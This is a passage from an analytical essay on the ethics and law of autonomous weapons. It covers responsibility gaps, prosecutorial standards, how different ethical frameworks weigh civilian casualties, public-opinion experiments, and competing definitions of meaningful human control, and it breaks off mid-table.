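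Heller points out that the officer who launches the drone understands this too. Heller's reply seems right for a short search of one hillside. It is weaker for a weapon that searches a whole province for many kinds of target, because the officer then knows so little about the coming deaths that he has little to understand. In his response to Schwarz and Renic, Heller also asks how human understanding would make war less violent. If critics think that it saves lives, evidence could prove them wrong. If they would insist on it even if more civilians died, he finds their position ethically problematic.

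Comparing two single strikes also leaves out part of what worries Schwarz and Renic. They think killing becomes more dangerous when it is systematic and anonymous and individuals surrender their judgement to the process. One autonomous strike on a mortar crew may look no worse than a pilot's, but an army that made thousands of such strikes could stop thinking of its targets as people. This is partly a prediction, and human bureaucracies have also organised killing on a huge scale. But those bureaucracies needed many people who could in principle have refused to take part, and automation reduces the number needed.

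Critics can also respond to the comparison with older weapons by condemning those weapons too. Sparrow notes that many people already feel uneasy about anonymous long-range killing, and perhaps especially about landmines. Most states have joined a treaty prohibiting anti-personnel mines, so long use does not prove that a weapon is acceptable.

Campaigners opposed landmines largely because they go on killing and maiming civilians for years after a war. Homing torpedoes also kill people whom nobody has chosen individually, but they seldom endanger civilians and have provoked much less protest. This suggests that people object to landmines mainly because they harm civilians, not because nobody decided on each death.

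### Tanks, missiles and approvals in seconds

None of these arguments applies when a ship's gun shoots down an incoming missile, or when a weapon attacks an unstaffed radar or an uncrewed drone, because the target is not a person. A tank has a crew, so if killing a person requires a fresh human decision, attacking a tank does too. A rule that let machines choose crewed tanks but not soldiers on foot as targets would therefore have to rest mostly on other grounds, such as tanks being easier to recognise.

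Human approval does not automatically satisfy the arguments either. Suppose decision-support software proposes the strike on the mortar crew and an officer approves it after 20 seconds. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues that people maintain respect for those affected to the extent that they still make the decision to kill. Whether the officer really makes that decision depends on what he considers. A pilot who has watched the men for an hour can decide in one second, but an officer who has just seen them and checks only that they are male has not considered whether they are fighters or whether to spare them.

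| Argument | A machine chooses a crewed tank | An officer approves an attack on a person in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A person must decide afresh (Heyns and Asaro) | Applies, because people die | Applies if the officer merely confirms the software's choice |
| Convention determines respect (Sparrow) | Doubtful, because homing torpedoes have provoked little protest | Depends on how the public regards such approvals |
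| Right reasons (Purves and colleagues) | Applies | Applies if the officer's only reason is that the software proposed the target |
| Permission between soldiers (Skerker and colleagues) | Applies if the weapon is sophisticated | Does not apply if the approval counts as the officer's own decision |
| Freedom not to shoot (Leveringhaus) | Applies, though attackers rarely see the crew | Applies in part, because the officer can refuse but knows too little to see why he might |

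Schwarz and Renic cite a report that an officer using Maven could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. They regard approval at that speed as a mechanical task. Anyone who opposes autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity should also object to much of this targeting, even though a person approves every strike. An army that banned autonomous weapons but kept approving targets at this rate would still lack much of the human judgement that the ban was meant to protect.

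## Who is responsible when a machine picks the wrong target?

Both strikes on the hillside killed the right men. Suppose the drone had instead killed three shepherds because its software mistook their tent poles for a mortar. The officer who launched it would never have seen them, its programmers would not have known about the hillside, and no court can try a drone. Critics call this a responsibility gap, meaning a wrongful harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

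### Sparrow's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has not made an error. It understands the situation and has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow argues that here there is nobody to try:

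1. An army fights justly only if someone is answerable for the people it kills.
2. The programmers are not answerable if they warned the army of the weapon's limits, or if the weapon has learned to act in ways they could not predict.
3. The commander is not answerable, because the weapon chose its own target and the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
4. The machine is not answerable, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
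5. Nobody is answerable, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect. He thinks that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemies, we treat them like vermin, and their families never learn who killed them and why. He allows for accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. For the fourth step, he adds that if a machine could really suffer, losing it would matter as much as losing a soldier, so there would be no point in sending it to fight instead.

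Sparrow's argument applies only to future machines that are independent enough to escape their commander's control but cannot bear blame themselves. He compares them to child soldiers. He likens the autonomous weapons of his day to long-range artillery, which can also kill the wrong people, and holds the officer who uses them responsible. By that reasoning, Harpy leaves no gap in responsibility.

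### Which steps do the replies reject?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to reject the third step. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the killings they carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not quite competent to do it, as when an adult lets a learner driver drive off alone. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusions about programmers and commanders, and argues that responsibility can be assigned through the military chain of command.

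These replies make commanders answerable for the risks they choose to take. But a weapon may kill a civilian even when the risk was small and worth taking. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for such a death, so they reject the first step too. They compare the death to the collapse of a bridge in a flood that engineers would expect once in 300 years. Nobody is at fault for the collapse if a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

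Simpson and Müller set two conditions for accepting this gap. The weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as is technically feasible. A weapon can fail this test even if it saves lives overall. Suppose soldiers' mistakes would kill ten people in each of two equally large districts, while a new weapon would kill one in the first and 15 in the second. The total would fall from 20 to 16, but the weapon would still be unacceptable by their reasoning, because people in the second district would face more danger for the benefit of others. The first condition is hard to check, since nobody knows how often soldiers attack the wrong target.

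Some philosophers suggest that an officer who knows a weapon may behave unpredictably could volunteer in advance to take the blame for whatever it does. Blaming her would then no longer be unfair, so this is also a way to reject the third step. But the philosophers who developed the idea in most detail would allow it only for non-lethal weapons, because an officer who launches a lethal one is risking other people's lives. A junior officer might also find it hard to refuse to take the blame.

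### What would a prosecutor have to prove?

A person can be morally to blame for carelessness, but a war crime usually requires a guiltier state of mind. Heller describes three. People act with intent if they use a weapon in order to commit the crime, with knowledge if they are aware that the crime is virtually certain to result, and recklessly if they know it could result and go ahead anyway. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness.

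An honest mistake rules out all three. In Heller's example, a soldier who destroys an ambulance because he sincerely believes it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) says that using a system nobody fully understands may be negligent if users can foresee that it might behave dangerously. On Heller's account, such negligence would not be enough to convict them of a war crime.

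Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. The standard here is lower, because a military commander can be guilty if he only should have known about the crimes. But nearly all scholars agree that a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If no person under the commander committed one either, there was no crime to prevent or punish. The odd result is that a court can convict a commander who should have known that his soldiers were about to murder civilians, but probably not one who should have known that his weapon was about to kill them by mistake.

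### A munition hits an ambulance

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition to search a supply road for enemy armoured troop carriers. It hits an armoured ambulance with a similar shape, killing the driver, a medic and a wounded soldier. The ambulance had a visible red cross, but the software had learned to recognise vehicles by their outlines.

The table shows roughly what each person would need to have known for a court that accepts recklessness to convict them. The state's responsibility, by contrast, does not depend on proving that any one official had a guilty mind.

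| Who | What they would have to have known | What could defeat the case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software confuses ambulances with troop carriers, and the army will use it near ambulances | The developer warned the army, or never considered ambulances |
| Tester | The weapon failed on ambulances in trials, and the test report left this out | No trial included an ambulance |
| Reviewing lawyer | The weapon could not reliably spare ambulances in the places where the army planned to use it | The lawyer saw only an overall accuracy figure |
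| Commander | Ambulances used the road, and the weapon might attack one | The commander relied on a report that the weapon had passed its tests |
| Operator | The munition was heading for an ambulance, and there was still time to stop it | The video was unclear or the link had failed |
| State | No particular person's knowledge is needed if its forces failed to take feasible precautions | Its forces took every feasible precaution |

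Several of these cases would be legally uncertain even if the person knew enough. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a weapon that is programmed to attack tanks but targets a bus full of civilians. The paper identifies a gap in how the law criminalises failures to act, so an operator who merely let the attack continue might escape conviction.

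Heller thinks that involving many people can make it easier to hold someone accountable, because only one of them needs to have a guilty mind. In his example, a programmer knows that a weapon cannot tell police uniforms from military ones, but the officer who launches it does not. He says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. That may be difficult, because aiding a crime normally requires that someone else committed it, and the officer did not. A prosecutor might have to argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through the unwitting officer.

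The bigger problem is that each person may know only part of what matters. Suppose the developer knows that the software handles unfamiliar vehicles badly, the tester knows that no trial included an ambulance, and the commander knows that there is a field hospital beside the road. Anyone who knew all three facts would be reckless to launch the munition, but nobody knows all three. Requiring developers and testers to give the commander these warnings would make an attack on an ambulance less likely, and would make it easier to hold the commander responsible if one happened.

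Whether someone "knew" can also depend on how many launches they approved. Suppose the munition mistakes one ambulance in 20 for a troop carrier and encounters two ambulances per launch. The chance of hitting at least one is about 10% for a single launch (1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10), which is far from virtual certainty. Over 30 launches, it rises to about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). A general who approves the whole campaign comes much closer to knowing that the weapon will hit an ambulance than an officer who approves one launch. A court might still hesitate to convict the general, because every army knows that some of its attacks will go wrong in a long war.

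### Are soldiers any more accountable?

Heller admits that no one is criminally responsible if an autonomous weapon makes an error that nobody foresaw. But he argues that the same is true when a soldier makes an honest mistake or a normally reliable missile malfunctions. He thinks this gap in responsibility is a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with soldiers.

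Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, find that the people responsible for mistaken attacks already often go unpunished. The American attack on the hospital in Kunduz killed 42 staff and patients. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none of them, and it punished nobody for the drone strike in Kabul. Hathaway and Khan argue that some attacks that militaries call mistakes are crimes, so the law may cover more of these attacks than the lack of prosecutions suggests.

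Bo argues that this record is not inevitable. She attributes it partly to a lack of political will and to laws written mainly to punish intended harm. Planning a strike also involves many people, so each can blame somebody else. For example, the analyst thinks the commander wanted a low casualty estimate, while the commander thinks the intelligence was sound. AI adds programmers, data labellers and testers to the people involved. Bo reported that, as of May 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system.

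Bo also doubts that accepting a weaker form of intent would solve the problem. The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an earlier article in which she considered one such form, *dolus eventualis*, where someone foresees a possible harm and accepts it. She concluded that even this form of intent would usually be absent when people and machines choose targets together, partly because working with the machine changes what people notice and understand.

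Heller and Sparrow measure the gap differently. Suppose soldiers wrongly destroy ten civilian vehicles in a campaign and someone is answerable for two of them, while autonomous weapons would have wrongly destroyed five, with nobody answerable for any. The number of unaccountable attacks falls from eight to five, which is what matters to Heller. But the share rises from 80% to 100%, and under Sparrow's principle it is wrong to use weapons that typically leave nobody answerable. The fall in the number seems more important than the rise in the share, since it means fewer victims. But if nobody has to answer for the weapons' errors, commanders and manufacturers have less reason to correct them, and the number may not stay low.

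Heller says an operator could hardly plead ignorance after seeing a weapon break the law once. This is a good reply only if the army investigates the first error and warns everyone who uses the weapon, because otherwise each new crew can honestly say that it did not know.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

People sometimes blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and its designers.

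One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and an indirect reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Early reports blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring faults and had workers cut corners when testing valves. The operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on information that other people's decisions had made unreliable.

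Elish's examples are civilian, but an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target is in a similar position. Requiring the officer's approval gives a court somebody to blame, but the officer still doesn't have enough information to prevent the error. Sparrow also thought that making commanders answer for a truly independent weapon would satisfy the duty to its victims only by being unfair to the commanders.

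### Responsibility of the state

Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examine state responsibility alongside individual criminal responsibility. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so the families of those killed in the ambulance would not need to identify a guilty programmer or officer to hold it responsible. Relying on state responsibility means rejecting Sparrow's first step if that step requires an individual to be answerable for each death.

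Holding the state responsible still leaves some victims without compensation. If the army took every feasible precaution and the error was reasonable, the attack may not have broken the law, so the state may owe no reparation. Simpson and Müller suggest comparing such cases to that of a drug company, which may owe compensation to a patient who suffers a rare side effect even if it was right to sell the drug. By the same reasoning, a state could compensate victims' families without anyone having to prove fault.

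Compensation would not satisfy those who want someone punished, and a state can avoid paying by denying what happened. States usually investigate their own attacks, and Ramming Chappell (2024) argues that flaws in American military investigations undermine accountability for civilian harm. Autonomous weapons could make investigations easier, because their software can record what the sensors detected, the classifier's confidence and who set the limits of the search. But a munition that explodes on impact may destroy its own records, so investigators would need a copy sent before the strike, which the weapon could not send if an enemy had jammed its signal or if it had been built without a transmitter.

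## How do different ethical premises change the answer?

People who agree on every fact about a weapon can still disagree about whether an army may use it, because they have different ideas of what makes killing in war wrong. In a hypothetical case, an army plans 100 comparable strikes on rocket launchers and can carry them out in three ways, all of which would destroy the same number of launchers. Drones operated remotely by human crews would kill 10 civilians, autonomous drones would kill 6, and autonomous drones with an officer reviewing each decision would kill 8.

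Review makes the results worse here because the officers, besides cancelling some bad strikes, order others that the software had rightly declined.

### Judging each use by its results

Someone who judges each use by its results would choose the autonomous drones without human review. Heller reasons this way when he asks a state to show that its weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers in the same setting. If the deaths reflect how often each method breaks the law, the reviewed drones pass this test too. But Heller sees no value in review for its own sake, and he wants people in the loop only where armies cannot trust the weapon.

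The verdict could change if the totals hide differences between settings. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* recommends asking whether a system is reliable for a given task and a particular user, rather than in general. Suppose 80 of the strikes are in open country, where the crews would kill 6 civilians and the autonomous drones 1, and 20 are in a city, where the crews would kill 4 and the drones 5. Under Heller's test, the army could then use the drones in open country but would keep the crews in the city. It would kill 5 civilians in all, fewer than if it used either method for every strike.

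This premise therefore supports deciding setting by setting whether to permit autonomous weapons, but it leaves open which results to count. Heller's test measures compliance with the law, but lawful attacks can also kill civilians. He assumes that better compliance is the best available way to reduce suffering, and admits that this is not self-evident because the law authorises as much violence as it restrains. A weapon that never broke the law but carried out every attack the law allowed could kill more civilians than soldiers who sometimes broke the law but often held back from lawful attacks.

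### Arkin's humane machine

Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that machines could fight more humanely than soldiers. He argues that a machine has no life of its own to protect, feels no fear or anger, and can process sensor data faster than people. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, give much the same reasons why such weapons might one day be better than people at sparing civilians. But Arkin also says, in a passage Eggert (2022) quotes in *Handle With Care*, that the weapons "must be constrained to adhere to the same laws as humans" or stay off the battlefield.

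These advantages could explain why the autonomous drones kill fewer civilians in the example. If a drone's software is unsure whether a family is near a launcher, the drone can fly lower for a better look, even if the enemy might shoot it down. But the remote crews can take the same risk with their aircraft, because they are not in danger either. Arkin's point about self-protection is much stronger when autonomous drones are compared with a patrol on the ground.

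Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, dispute that dispassionate killing is an improvement. They note that systematic killing has long been associated with some of the worst episodes in history, yet people increasingly present it as desirable in war. A machine without anger will not take revenge, but it will also carry out a massacre if ordered to. Arkin's case therefore depends on who gives the orders as well as on how well the machine follows them.

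### Judging the general rule by its results

An official writing a rule for every army has to consider what happens once the weapon is common. The autonomous drones kill 6 civilians per 100 strikes, compared with 10 for crews, but they may also be cheap and easy to use, so an army might strike more often. If it makes more than about 167 strikes where crews would have made 100, it will kill more civilians than the crews would have (167 × 0.06 ≈ 10). The extra strikes might shorten the war, so the official would need to estimate that effect too.

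Other armies will also buy or copy the drones. Suppose ten armies adopt them for 100 strikes each. Nine use them carefully and each spares 4 civilians, saving 36 in total. The tenth sends them into a crowded city and kills 50 people where its crews would have killed 10. Permitting the drones then leads to four more deaths overall, although nine of the ten armies pass Heller's test. A government could also use the drones against its own people without having to find soldiers willing to fire.

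The same arithmetic can count against a ban. If the nine careful armies obey the ban and the tenth does not, 36 more people die and no one is saved. The answer depends mostly on how armies would respond to a ban, and there is little evidence about this. Even for piloted drones, arguments that they make leaders too willing to go to war have rested largely on anecdote, according to *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*.

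This premise tends to support simple rules that outsiders can check. Inspectors could more easily check whether an army has bought thousands of small drones designed to hunt people than whether its drones outperform its crews in open country, because the army would keep the performance data secret. A rule-maker might therefore prohibit a whole type of weapon, even knowing that some uses would save lives.

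### Duties and rights

Some people who think human dignity requires a person to make each decision to kill would reject the unreviewed drones, whatever their record. They could accept the reviewed drones if the officer really decides, even though two more civilians would die. Others share this objection but would let a large enough benefit outweigh it. For Purves and colleagues, a 90% fall in civilian deaths might be enough. The unreviewed drones reduce civilian deaths by only 40%, to 6, so someone with that threshold could reject them but accept drones that reduced deaths to 1.

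The philosopher Linda Eggert raises a different objection, that even lawful killing can wrong its victims. International humanitarian law gives Russian soldiers invading Ukraine the same permission to kill as the Ukrainians defending it, and the same allowance for proportionate harm to civilians. Eggert calls this morally absurd, because no harm is proportionate to an unjust goal.

She still thinks there are good reasons for the law to treat human soldiers this way. Soldiers often cannot tell whether their cause is just, governments deceive or force some of them into fighting, and it would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend their lives. But a robot has no life to defend, and nobody can deceive or threaten it. Eggert concludes that these reasons do not justify letting machines kill people who have a moral right not to be harmed.

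Eggert considers the reply that the robot is only a weapon and the people who launch it may be as deceived as any soldier. She answers that a law suited to human conduct need not suit killing that people have automated. Her answer is only partly convincing. If a frightened conscript launches a drone to defend his trench, her reasons for excusing him seem as strong as if he had fired a rifle. They are weaker for an officer who is safe and has time to think.

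Eggert's standard is also hard to apply, because no sensor can detect whether an enemy soldier is fighting under duress. On her view, the three totals are not enough to decide the matter, because they leave out the soldiers killed at the launchers, some of whom may have done nothing to lose their right to life. The answer would depend on who those soldiers were and whether the war was just. She does not take a final position on a ban, but she would require the rules for these weapons to protect individual rights more strictly than existing law does.

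Respecting each civilian's rights can also conflict with reducing the total number of civilians killed. The 6 people whom the autonomous drones kill may not all be among the 10 whom the crews would have killed. The drones might spare 8 of those 10 but kill 4 others, who could complain that they would have lived if the army had used its crews.

In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu offer a possible answer. They argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a person to do, partly because a programmer does not know who will gain and who will lose. If everyone in the area is equally likely to be among the 4, choosing the drones lowers everyone's risk, so each resident has a reason to agree to it in advance. This answer fails if the army can predict who will lose, for example because the software often mistakes one kind of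 farm vehicle for a launcher.

In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) also weighs fewer deaths against the value of remedying wrongs afterwards. Suppose courts could hold someone responsible for all 10 deaths the crews caused, but for none of the 6 the drones caused. Eggert doubts that anyone should prefer the 10 deaths for that reason, since preventing rights violations matters more than remedying them.

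### How should soldiers and civilians share the risk?

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that commanders have a duty not to expose their own soldiers to needless lethal risk. If two methods would achieve a just goal equally well and are otherwise equally acceptable, the commander must choose the one safer for the soldiers. Strawser used this principle to defend remotely piloted drones. The principle does not support replacing drone crews with software, because the crews are already far from danger.

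Now suppose enemy jamming makes remote piloting impossible, so the army has to send patrols. The patrols would kill the same 10 civilians and lose 5 soldiers. Autonomous drones would save the 5 soldiers and 4 of the civilians, so Strawser's principle seems to require their use. But he also helped develop the objection that machines cannot kill for the right reasons, and anyone who accepts that objection would not consider patrols and autonomous drones otherwise equally acceptable.

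The choice is harder if the drones protect soldiers at the expense of civilians. Suppose they would kill 12 civilians instead of 6. The patrols would lead to 15 deaths in all and the drones to 12, so someone who counted every life equally would still choose the drones. Strawser's duty no longer settles the choice, because the drones are worse in another morally important way. Michael Walzer has argued that soldiers must accept some extra danger to spare civilians, who have not taken up arms.

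Simpson and Müller would also reject the drones here, because they require that civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human army. On their reading of just war theory, saving 5 soldiers does not justify 2 extra civilian deaths.

Fairness might even require drones to kill fewer civilians than the patrols. Soldiers under fire cannot always wait for a clearer view, and the danger they face partly justifies the risk to civilians. Drones remove that danger. If they still killed 10 civilians, the army would keep the whole benefit of the new weapon. It could instead accept losing some drones so that they can look more closely before attacking, which is how Arkin thinks machines should be used. This premise supports requiring an army to make civilians safer when it makes its own soldiers safer. Strawser's duty also doesn't address the worry that leaders will start more wars when fewer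 of their soldiers may die.

### Virtue and practical judgement

In virtue ethics, the right action is what a person of good character and sound judgement would do. Writing about military AI, Wood and Rebera emphasise practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for when no rule covers it. Software might correctly identify enemy soldiers and still miss something that should make an attacker hesitate. Wood and Rebera think people can responsibly use military systems that nobody fully understands if they have good judgement and know enough about what the systems do.

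They also treat judgement as a finite resource. Suppose the reviewing officer in the example has time to study only 20 of the 100 strikes properly. If the officer tries to review all 100, each gets little more than a glance, which could explain why review makes the results worse. Concentrating on the 20 most doubtful strikes might bring the deaths below 6. A defender of practical judgement would therefore keep the officer but assign them only the most doubtful strikes, and would expect armies to train people for this work.

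Wood and Rebera argue that these human abilities cannot be reduced to rules, because otherwise engineers could have programmed them, and probably would have. That does not show that a machine could never match them, since a neural network can learn to recognise a tank without anyone writing rules for what one looks like. Researchers could test whether people notice morally important details that software misses. If experienced officers with time to study the doubtful strikes still made the results worse, there would be much less reason to keep them involved. Someone might still worry that soldiers who never make such decisions will lose the ability to judge when to launch the weapon.

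### How sure must the army be?

The numbers in this example would be uncertain if they came from a trial of only 100 strikes with crews and 100 with autonomous drones. If the drones were really no better, and each death were independent, the drones would still cause 6 or fewer of the 16 deaths about 23% of the time. In a trial ten times as large, with 100 deaths from crewed strikes and 60 from drone strikes, a gap at least that large in the drones' favour would arise by chance only about one time in 1,000. Real strikes often kill several civilians at once, so the deaths are not independent and an army would need even more data.

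An army must also ask how badly the drones could perform outside the trial. Suppose they will kill either 6 civilians or, if the enemy learns to fool them, 20. If *p* is the army's confidence in the lower figure, the expected number of deaths is

6*p* + 20(1 − *p*)

This is below the crews' 10 only if *p* is more than about 71%. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcome would want to be surer than that.

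A cautious army would therefore keep using its crews until the evidence improves. But if the drones really are better, the army kills 4 extra civilians for every 100 strikes it leaves to its crews. A sensible compromise is to use the drones first where mistakes would harm few people, and to expand their use only as the evidence accumulates. The burden of proof in Heller's test has a similar effect, although he doesn't say how strong the proof must be.

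### Would better performance change your mind?

Heller asks Schwarz and Renic whether they would still oppose autonomous weapons that caused less harm than soldiers do, a question that could be put to any critic. He says that he himself will join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if the weapons cannot comply with the law better than soldiers. He expects that Sparrow would change his mind if the machines proved better, but is less sure about others.

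The question helps to separate two arguments that Schwarz and Renic make together. The first is that machines cannot understand killing, which in their view makes autonomous weapons intrinsically evil. The second is that the weapons fail when judged by results, for which they cite the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. Good evidence that the drones kill 6 civilians where crews kill 10 would weaken the second argument but not the first.

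People can answer "no" to Heller's question without relying on a moral principle. They may accept that the drones do better in every strike and still oppose them because cheap drones will spread to reckless governments. This objection rests only on consequences, including those beyond individual strikes. It helps to also ask whether they would still object if allowing these weapons reduced the total number of deaths in war. Only those who would are relying on something other than consequences.

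### How the public answers

Polls show that most people oppose autonomous weapons, but they don't show what would change people's minds. *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) reports that in December 2020, 62% of respondents in 28 countries opposed using these weapons and 21% supported it. Of the opponents, 66% said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line.

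In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested how firm this opposition was with 999 American adults. Participants read about a United Nations-backed force that had located a suspected Boko Haram training camp in a Nigerian village, then chose between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, and told one group that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths.

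With no information about risk, only 7% of participants chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when participants learned that both drones were equally likely to make mistakes, and rose another tenfold when the autonomous drone was somewhat less likely to make them. These odds imply that support rose to roughly 13% and then 60%. A larger advantage in accuracy had no significant further effect.

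This suggests that much of the opposition depends on a factual belief that autonomous drones make more mistakes than piloted ones. In a separate survey of 300 people who received no information about risk, participants estimated the chance of a mistake at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But roughly 40% of the main experiment's participants chose the pilot even when told the machine was more accurate. Some may have objected on principle, while others may not have believed the figures.

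Promising that officers would be accountable made no significant difference. Most people in another survey thought it would be harder to hold someone responsible for an autonomous drone's mistakes, but this belief did not predict which drone they chose. People who were more concerned about dignity were somewhat less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many set the concern aside when that drone was more accurate. When asked directly, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two kinds of killing, although 41% considered killing by the autonomous drone less ethical.

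Later work supports the main result outside the United States. For *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Overall support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three countries.

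Other recent surveys found more resistance on principle. In *Morally opposed?* (2026), Horowitz and Maxey report that moral conviction is common among Americans, though some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle were less supportive of that use, but not of military AI in general.

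These results matter politically because campaigners for a ban cite public opinion and the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that refers to the "dictates of public conscience". In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter argued that an earlier experiment by Michael Horowitz prompted people to think about military usefulness and measured when they would abandon their moral concerns, not what those concerns were. Horowitz defended his approach, which treats opposition as dependent on context, in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016).

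Carpenter's criticism applies less to Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, who also asked people about dignity and let them explain their choices. But she is right that being willing to accept a weapon under certain conditions is not the same as making a considered moral judgement. The experiments show that many people would change their minds if machines became more accurate, but not whether they should.

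### Where the premises agree

For each ethical premise, the table shows which facts matter most, who should choose the targets in the original case, and what kind of rule follows.

| Premise | Decisive facts | Preferred decision-maker | Implied rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of each use | Whether the machine does at least as well as soldiers in that setting | The machine, without review | Permit each use that the state can justify |
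| Results of the general rule | How far the weapons spread, and how many extra strikes and wars follow | The machine if use stays limited, otherwise crews | Restrict or ban types that are easy to copy and misuse |
| Duties and rights | Whether a person really decides, and whether those killed had a right not to be harmed | Crews, or a machine with genuine review | Do not let machines choose people to kill, or protect rights more strictly than existing law |
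| Fair sharing of risk | Whether any group of civilians faces more danger | The machine, if it lowers the risk for all of them | Make civilians safer when soldiers become safer |
| Virtue and practical judgement | Whether trained people notice what software misses | The machine for clear cases, a trained person for doubtful ones | Train people and save their attention for hard cases |
| Caution under uncertainty | How strong the evidence is, and how bad a failure could be | Crews, until the evidence improves | Start with low-risk uses and expand in stages |

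The premises lead to the same answer in more cases than the table suggests. None gives a good reason to use an autonomous weapon that would kill more civilians than soldiers would in the same place, at least when soldiers could do the job without much greater danger to themselves. None gives a strong reason to forbid using a ship's autonomous gun to shoot down missiles over an empty sea. All of them also imply that it is not worth having an officer approve targets without examining them, because such approval does little to prevent mistakes, involves no real decision to kill and uses no practical judgement.

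People with different ethical premises disagree most about weapons that attack people and make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Better tests could persuade Heller or a cautious commander to accept such a weapon, but not someone who thinks only a person may decide to kill. But people can support the same limit for different reasons. Amanda Sharkey (2018) advises opponents of autonomous weapons to draw on several kinds of objection rather than dignity alone. For example, a ban on small drones that hunt people could appeal both to those who think such killing violates human dignity and to those who mainly fear that the drones will spread.

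## What must human control consist of?

People who disagree about why machines should not choose targets often agree that a person should stay in control. They use three main phrases for this. Campaigners and many states call for "meaningful human control", American policy uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the GGE's drafts use "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Some governments mix these phrases. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", while the surrounding doctrine refers to meaningful human control. But the three standards would permit different weapons.

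### What each standard permits

The disarmament group Article 36 brought the term "meaningful human control" into the debate. According to Heller, most definitions follow three conditions that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, set out in 2014. A person must be fully aware of what is happening in the target area, have enough time to think about the target, and be able to stop the attack quickly.

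Article 36 puts more weight on preparation. Its *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* calls for informed moral and legal assessments, predictable weapons, and limits on targets, time and area. Users must also understand the weapon and its likely effects in the place where they will use it. None of this requires anyone to watch the weapon in flight.

The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A 2018 American government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that an officer can exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding when, where and why to launch. The directive also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before troops receive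 them. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent need.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December, ties control to the purpose of keeping the weapon's use and effects within the law. It lists measures that states "should" take, including restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objects", which seems to exclude weapons that target people.

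The table applies the three standards to three weapons, using the campaign group's conditions for meaningful human control.

| Weapon | Meaningful human control | Directive 3000.09 | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A munition that hunts howitzers, with a self-destruct timer but no radio link | No, because nobody can see the target or stop the attack | Yes, after senior review | Yes, within limits on time, area and targets |
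| A drone that picks out soldiers while an operator watches, with time to stop it | Yes | Yes, after senior review | No, if "military objects" excludes people |
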